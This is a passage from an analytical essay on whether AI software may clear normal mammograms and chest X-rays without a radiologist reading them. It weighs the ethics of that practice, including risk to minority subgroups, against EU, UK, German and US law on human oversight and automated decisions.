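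Judging a screening policy by how it turns out for each patient seems to forbid too much. England invites women for mammograms every three years, and some of them develop cancers that a yearly mammogram would have found. Having a third reader check each scan would also find a few more. Defenders can reply that a duty to take every possible precaution would be a heavy burden on everyone. This is true, but it is reasonable to avoid that burden only because each precaution is so unlikely to help, so the reply relies on the same probabilities that judging by outcomes was supposed to exclude.

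Judging a policy by people's chances beforehand seems to permit too much. Suppose a hospital chose a few people by lottery for deadly experiments that led to cures for many more. Before the draw, this might improve everyone's chances of survival. Frick answers that a policy must also be justifiable at each later step, and when the doctors come for the person whose name they drew, they know who she is and that she has nothing to gain. An exclusion has no such step, because nobody goes ahead knowing that Joan is about to lose.

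Joan might reply that the programme didn't know only because it had decided not to have a radiologist look. This is a fair point, but every health service has to stop looking somewhere, and radiologists might have found more disease elsewhere in the time needed for the 3,600 or so readings per additional cancer in Córdoba.

Judging beforehand therefore seems the better way to choose a policy, provided that the bargain is good for each woman. Joan's actual loss still matters to what the programme owes her afterwards, such as an explanation and compensation. The strength of her complaint also depends on how the programme uses the time it saves. If radiologists use it to examine women who have found a lump, one of those women may have as much to lose as Joan did, and even a contractualist who judges afterwards could decide by how many women stand to lose on each side. If the programme only cuts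 its budget, Joan's complaint is much harder to answer.

### When the programme knows who will lose

The argument from chances also assumes that every woman faces roughly the same odds. Suppose the software clears 20,000 scans and misses 11 cancers that radiologists would have found, five of them in a minority of 2,000 women. The average risk is about one in 1,800, but it is one in 400 for women in the minority and one in 3,000 for everyone else. A woman in the minority can object before anyone has scanned her. Her complaint is about more than bad luck, because the people running the programme could have known that they were offering her worse odds.

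Some real differences are nearly this large. Fewer than half of the women in Córdoba had tomosynthesis, but they accounted for nine of the 11 misses and gained little in return. Under one rule in the Norwegian simulation, the software would have cleared scans that scored 8 or 9 for women with the densest breasts, while a reader would have checked scans with the same scores for other women.

There is less evidence about ethnicity for certified products. Nash and colleagues mention studies that found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups but give no figures. Ploug and Holm cite a cautionary example from outside imaging, a program that American hospitals widely used to select patients for extra care. Correcting its bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

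Software may miss cancers at a higher rate in one group of women without treating them unfairly, because cancer may be more common in that group or radiologists may miss more of its cancers too. The programme has to compare software clearance with double reading in the same women. If clearing scans without a radiologist leaves them worse off, their complaint stands even if others gain more. An opt-out isn't enough, because it leaves them to discover and correct the programme's mistake.

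For tomosynthesis, the programme can simply keep radiologists reading the scans. Sorting women by ethnicity is more awkward, because records may be wrong or missing and women may distrust a service that handles their scans differently. A programme could instead set a stricter operating point for everyone, one that keeps the risk acceptable in the group for which the software works worst. Radiologists would then read more scans, and all the women would share the burden.

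Small groups remain a problem because a programme may never find enough cancers among them to measure the difference. If it screens only 2,000 women from a minority, far fewer than Kelly and colleagues think such a check needs, it can't tell them that the exclusion is as safe for them as for others. It should say so in the invitation, pool its results with those of other programmes, and offer these women a radiologist's reading until it knows.

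## What law and professional guidance require

If the law required a human reader, Joan would not need a moral argument for one. Laws on medical products govern what a company may sell, and in Europe they allow software to clear scans alone. Laws on X-rays and screening govern who may interpret an image, and several require a person to interpret every image. A hospital has to obey both, so it might still not be allowed to use CE-marked software as the manufacturer intends.

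### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers every Class IIb product, including ChestLink and Vara's. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer (the "provider") to design the system so that the hospital or screening programme (the "deployer") can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026.

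**Paragraph 1** requires that "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies, can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Monitoring software such as Vara's can help them do this, but it does not count as a natural person.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a clinic using screening software on a woman who has found a lump.

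Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer can build the measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

**Paragraph 4** lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how each item applies to normal-case exclusion.

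| Overseers must be able to | In a normal-case exclusion |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | They know which cancers it misses and notice if it starts to miss more |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | They remember that a normal report can be wrong |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | They know that "normal" means a score below the operating point |
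| (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use it, or override or reverse its output | They can send a scan to a radiologist whatever its score, or withdraw a normal report |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | They can return every scan to radiologists |

Point (a) may be the hardest to satisfy, because staff at a single site could take decades to notice that its miss rate had doubled. Article 14 requires that people be able to "duly monitor" the system but doesn't specify how large a fault they must be able to detect.

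**Paragraph 5** applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A director who is responsible for the software but cannot stop it would not meet this requirement.

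### Must someone look at every scan?

The case for reading Article 14 as allowing system-level oversight goes like this:

1. Paragraph 1 requires people to oversee the system while it is in use. It does not require them to confirm each output.
2. Paragraph 3 adjusts oversight to the system's level of autonomy, so it assumes that some lawful high-risk systems act with a good deal of autonomy.
3. Paragraph 5 does forbid people to act on an output before anyone has verified it, but only in remote biometric identification.
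4. If the legislators had wanted the same for medical software, they could have written it in.
5. Article 14 therefore allows software to clear scans that nobody reviews, as long as people oversee the software.

Nothing in the first four paragraphs makes a decision wait for even one reviewer. Point (b) also says that automation bias matters "in particular" for systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker, which suggests that other high-risk systems have no such person. Both points weaken a possible objection to the fourth step, which is that paragraph 5 requires two people for face recognition, so the legislators may have assumed one reviewer everywhere and added a second for that case.

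The contrary argument starts from point (d):

1. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation.
2. A person can use this power only if she has some reason to doubt the output.
3. In a normal-case exclusion nobody looks at the cleared scans, so usually nobody has a reason to doubt any of them.
4. The power to override is therefore empty for false normal results, where patients need it most.
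5. To give the power any substance, a person has to see every scan.

Official guidance partly supports both sides. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which representatives of the member states endorsed, says that manufacturers should design medical AI to allow human intervention in critical decisions. But it also refers to supervision by "healthcare professionals and institutions", and an institution can supervise a system without reviewing each case. It also says that people should not be able to intervene in some cases, such as when interrupting a highly autonomous surgical device would endanger the patient. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

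The first argument is stronger, because point (d) requires that staff be able to intervene, not that they review each scan. To have that ability, they need working ways to request a reading, divert a scan and withdraw results. Software that did not record which scans it had cleared would probably not meet this requirement. But a programme could provide all of this and still miss Joan's cancer, because staff could have reversed her result but had no reason to.

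### The rules until August 2028

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that this is a year later than planned. The final compromise also left out a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the Act's requirements would not have applied to them directly.

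Vara says the Act requires a human to stay "on the loop" in high-risk uses, and offers its monitoring system as the way to comply. That phrase does not appear in Article 14. The Next Web calls the company "early rather than compliant" because the duty has not begun. Under the Act's transitional rules, a product already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vara changed its underlying models three times during the PRAIM study, so the exemption might not cover its product for long.

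Until then, the main European law for this software is the Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2017. It contains no rule that a person must review a device's results. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, it requires manufacturers to do the following:

- show in a clinical evaluation that the device is safe and performs as intended, with data that represent the intended patients
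- manage risks throughout the device's life, first by safer design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and last by giving users safety information
- tell users clearly what the device is for and where its limits lie
- continue to monitor the device after selling it

Human oversight can be one of the protective measures. The regulation does not require a reader if the manufacturer can show that the risk is acceptable without one, and the certificates for ChestLink and Vara confirm this. The coordination group acknowledges that the regulation doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. A Class IIb certificate is also limited as proof in practice, because a notified body only has to examine the technical documentation for a representative sample of a manufacturer's similar devices.

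The 2028 date may also cause problems. Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies, warns in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that they may need a new official designation before they can assess medical devices under the AI Act. It complains that legislators let almost two years pass without making that possible.

### Is a normal result an automated decision?

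Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a low score for someone, and a lender then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, much as a hospital might argue that its software only produces a score or a report and a doctor decides. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument because it would let the agency avoid the rule when a person acted last, and because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also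 read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

This reasoning affects the two kinds of scan differently. If the smoker's doctor weighs the normal report against his weight loss and orders a CT scan anyway, she has not drawn strongly on the report. If she relies on it and sends him home, the report looks much like SCHUFA's score. In breast screening, no doctor reviews Joan's normal result before the letter goes out, so the decision is plainly automated.

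A court would probably find that the result affects her significantly, though the SCHUFA judgment did not address this question. The result decides whether she has further tests now or waits years for another mammogram, and guidance from Europe's data protection authorities lists decisions about access to health services among those with significant effects. A programme could argue that the result takes nothing away from her, since she can still see her doctor and attend the next screen, and that it is nearly always right. But the legal test has to apply before anyone knows which women have cancer, so it makes more sense to judge this kind of decision by the effects it can have than by the harmless result most women receive.

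A programme also could not convincingly argue that its decisions are not solely automated on the grounds that people chose the operating point. People configure every automated system, including SCHUFA's, so no decision would count as solely automated under that argument.

If Article 22 applies, the programme needs an exception. Because health data have special protection, either the patient must give explicit consent, or a law must authorise the decision for reasons of substantial public interest and include suitable safeguards. Nash and colleagues understate Article 22 by describing it as a right to opt out. Under an opt-out, software would clear the scan of a woman who ignored the leaflet, whereas a requirement for explicit consent would keep her human readers in place until she agreed to give them up. A national programme that did not want to collect hundreds of thousands of consents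 would need legislation.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

When Nash and colleagues published their article in April 2026, the UK had already passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to replace Article 22. The Act allows automated decisions more freely in general but keeps the restriction for decisions that use health data, with exceptions much like the European ones. People subject to a permitted automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

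The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Signing a batch of normal reports without opening the images would probably not qualify.

Meaningful human involvement sounds like meaningful human control, but under British data law it requires someone to take part in the particular decision, whereas the philosophers' concept of control requires someone to answer for the system. In normal-case exclusion, the director can satisfy the tracing condition without seeing any scan, even though she has had no part in the decision about Joan. An exclusion could therefore be under meaningful human control and still lack meaningful human involvement.

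### Do British radiation rules forbid it?

Nash and colleagues make the stronger claim that a different law, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R), currently prohibits autonomous reporting in the UK because a human operator must be the final signatory. They cite only a general web page of the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, so the claim needs checking against the regulations themselves.

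The regulations require the employer, usually a hospital trust, to take steps to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure. Since an amendment in 2024, they have defined clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". They do not mention a final signatory or explicitly prohibit software from doing the evaluation, but official guidance does prohibit it. The UK government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* treats interpretation software as optional equipment that can support an evaluation "but cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, guidance for England, says that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation.

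Nash and colleagues are right about the result, at least as the authorities read the law, although "final signatory" describes the rule loosely. If a hospital named a radiologist as responsible for thousands of evaluations she never looked at, the word "responsible" might allow it, but "interpretation" would make it difficult, because someone who has not seen an image has hardly interpreted it. The government's guidance rules it out. A court could read the regulations differently, but a hospital would have to risk enforcement action to find out.

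Even if Parliament let software make clinical evaluations, a score based on the image alone would cover only half of the definition, because the "implications" of the smoker's normal X-ray depend on his symptoms.

IR(ME)R is less protective than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it covers only ionising radiation, so it applies to X-rays, mammograms and CT scans but not to MRI, ultrasound or retinal photographs. That limit makes little sense for a rule about human oversight of AI. Second, the trained person it requires need not be a radiologist. Specially trained radiographers already report X-rays, and a hospital's procedures can allow other doctors to evaluate the images they have requested. A hospital could therefore have software sort the X-rays and leave the referring doctor to confirm the normal ones. This would satisfy the rule and take those X-rays off the radiologists' worklist,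 but the referring doctor might be less able than a radiologist to find what the software had missed.

### European radiation law and Germany's two readers

The British regulations grew out of European law. The 2013 Euratom directive, which sets basic radiation safety standards for EU countries, requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. That responsibility includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional who is entitled to take clinical responsibility under national rules.

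Read strictly, the directive requires a health professional to evaluate each image, because it refers to responsibility for "individual medical exposures". Read more loosely, it lets the practitioner take responsibility for an evaluation done by software, much as she does for the work of a scanner. The directive lets her delegate practical tasks such as handling equipment and processing images, but its list of these tasks does not include evaluation, which supports the strict reading. However, the directive does not mention autonomous software, and it leaves a great deal to national law. One can conclude only that each country is free to forbid normal-case exclusion and perhaps free to allow it.

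Germany's screening rules are much more specific. They require two doctors to read each mammogram independently, and a conference to discuss cases in which a reader suspects cancer, so a programme could not drop to one reader or none. PRAIM complied because radiologists still read every mammogram. Germany's screening programme is a major customer of Vara, a German company, but cannot use the function for which Vara has just received a certificate. According to The Next Web, Vara also offers its monitoring system to customers whose national guidelines bar autonomous triage.

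Germany could change this without amending European product law. The screening directive is issued by the Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what statutory insurance covers. The committee had no certified product of this kind to consider until September 2026.

### The United States

American screening usually relies on one reader, so normal-case exclusion would remove the only person who reads the mammogram. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a federal law, is an obstacle because it requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Regulations under the Act require each written report to name the "interpreting physician", which a report issued by software alone could not do. That physician must also keep in practice by reading at least 960 mammograms every two years.

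The law does not cover chest X-rays, for which the main federal obstacle is the FDA's authorisation of the software. The agency defines radiology triage programs as devices that do not "remove cases from a reading queue" and that leave the usual reading in place for every patient. A program in this category can move an urgent scan to the top of the worklist but cannot take a normal scan off it.

Despite this definition, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a new category for such software, as the makers of IDx-DR did, if it can show that the device is safe and effective. No product for clearing chest X-rays or mammograms without a physician appears to have met this standard. If one did, state laws on the practice of medicine could still restrict its use, and insurers might pay only for a physician's interpretation. The requirement for an interpreting physician would also still apply to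 mammograms.

### What the radiology societies accept

Professional guidance cannot forbid a workflow, but courts and hospital managers consult it to judge whether practice is careful. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) give the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials*. AI should be an optional aid, and radiologists may overrule its findings without explaining why in the report. The authors also think AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers in double reading, provided that programmes track recalls, biopsies and cancers found. They do not recommend replacing both readers, and they find too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, although radiologists may use it there alongside their own reading.

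These recommendations appeared in August 2025, before the Córdoba trial's results and MASAI's interval cancer results were published. The society's main reservation was the lack of long-term results. MASAI has since provided some, but not for mammograms that no radiologist reads.

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The college does not oppose it permanently, but wants regulators to demand more evidence the more autonomous a tool is and the more its output could affect patients. It also asks for a national system for clinicians to report errors. A few weeks later, it joined physicists and radiographers in stating that AI must enhance clinical expertise, not replace it. The Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026)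 sets out the groups' call for clear regulation and a properly trained workforce.

Radiologists have an interest in rules that require radiologists, which is a reason to examine their evidence as well as their conclusions. Some of the college's own figures strengthen the economic case for removing scans from radiologists' worklists altogether. In its 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments said AI had made no difference to their workload and 37% said it had increased it.

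The British position could change. In September 2026, a national commission on healthcare AI recommended introducing new tools in stages and monitoring them continuously, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). A cautious trial of letting AI clear normal scans without a radiologist would fit that approach, but it would still need a change to the radiation rules.

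The American societies took a firmer line in 2020. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America jointly told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without much more rigorous testing and surveillance. Their letter predates ChestLink's certificate and the screening trials, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept now.

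### Which rules allow it

| Rule | Must a person review every case? | Normal-case exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Permits, for certified products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from August 2028) | Not expressly; people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Leaves open, but probably permits |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, unless the patient explicitly consents or a law authorises the decision | Probably forbids without one of these |
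| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Probably, with similar exceptions | Probably forbids without one of these |
| Euratom directive | A practitioner must be responsible for each evaluation | Leaves open |
| IR(ME)R, as British authorities read it | Yes, though the person need not be a radiologist | Forbids |
| German screening rules | Yes, two doctors | Forbids |
| US Mammography Quality Standards Act | Yes, a qualified physician | Forbids |
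| FDA device rules, for chest X-rays | Yes for existing triage software; a new category could differ | Leaves open |
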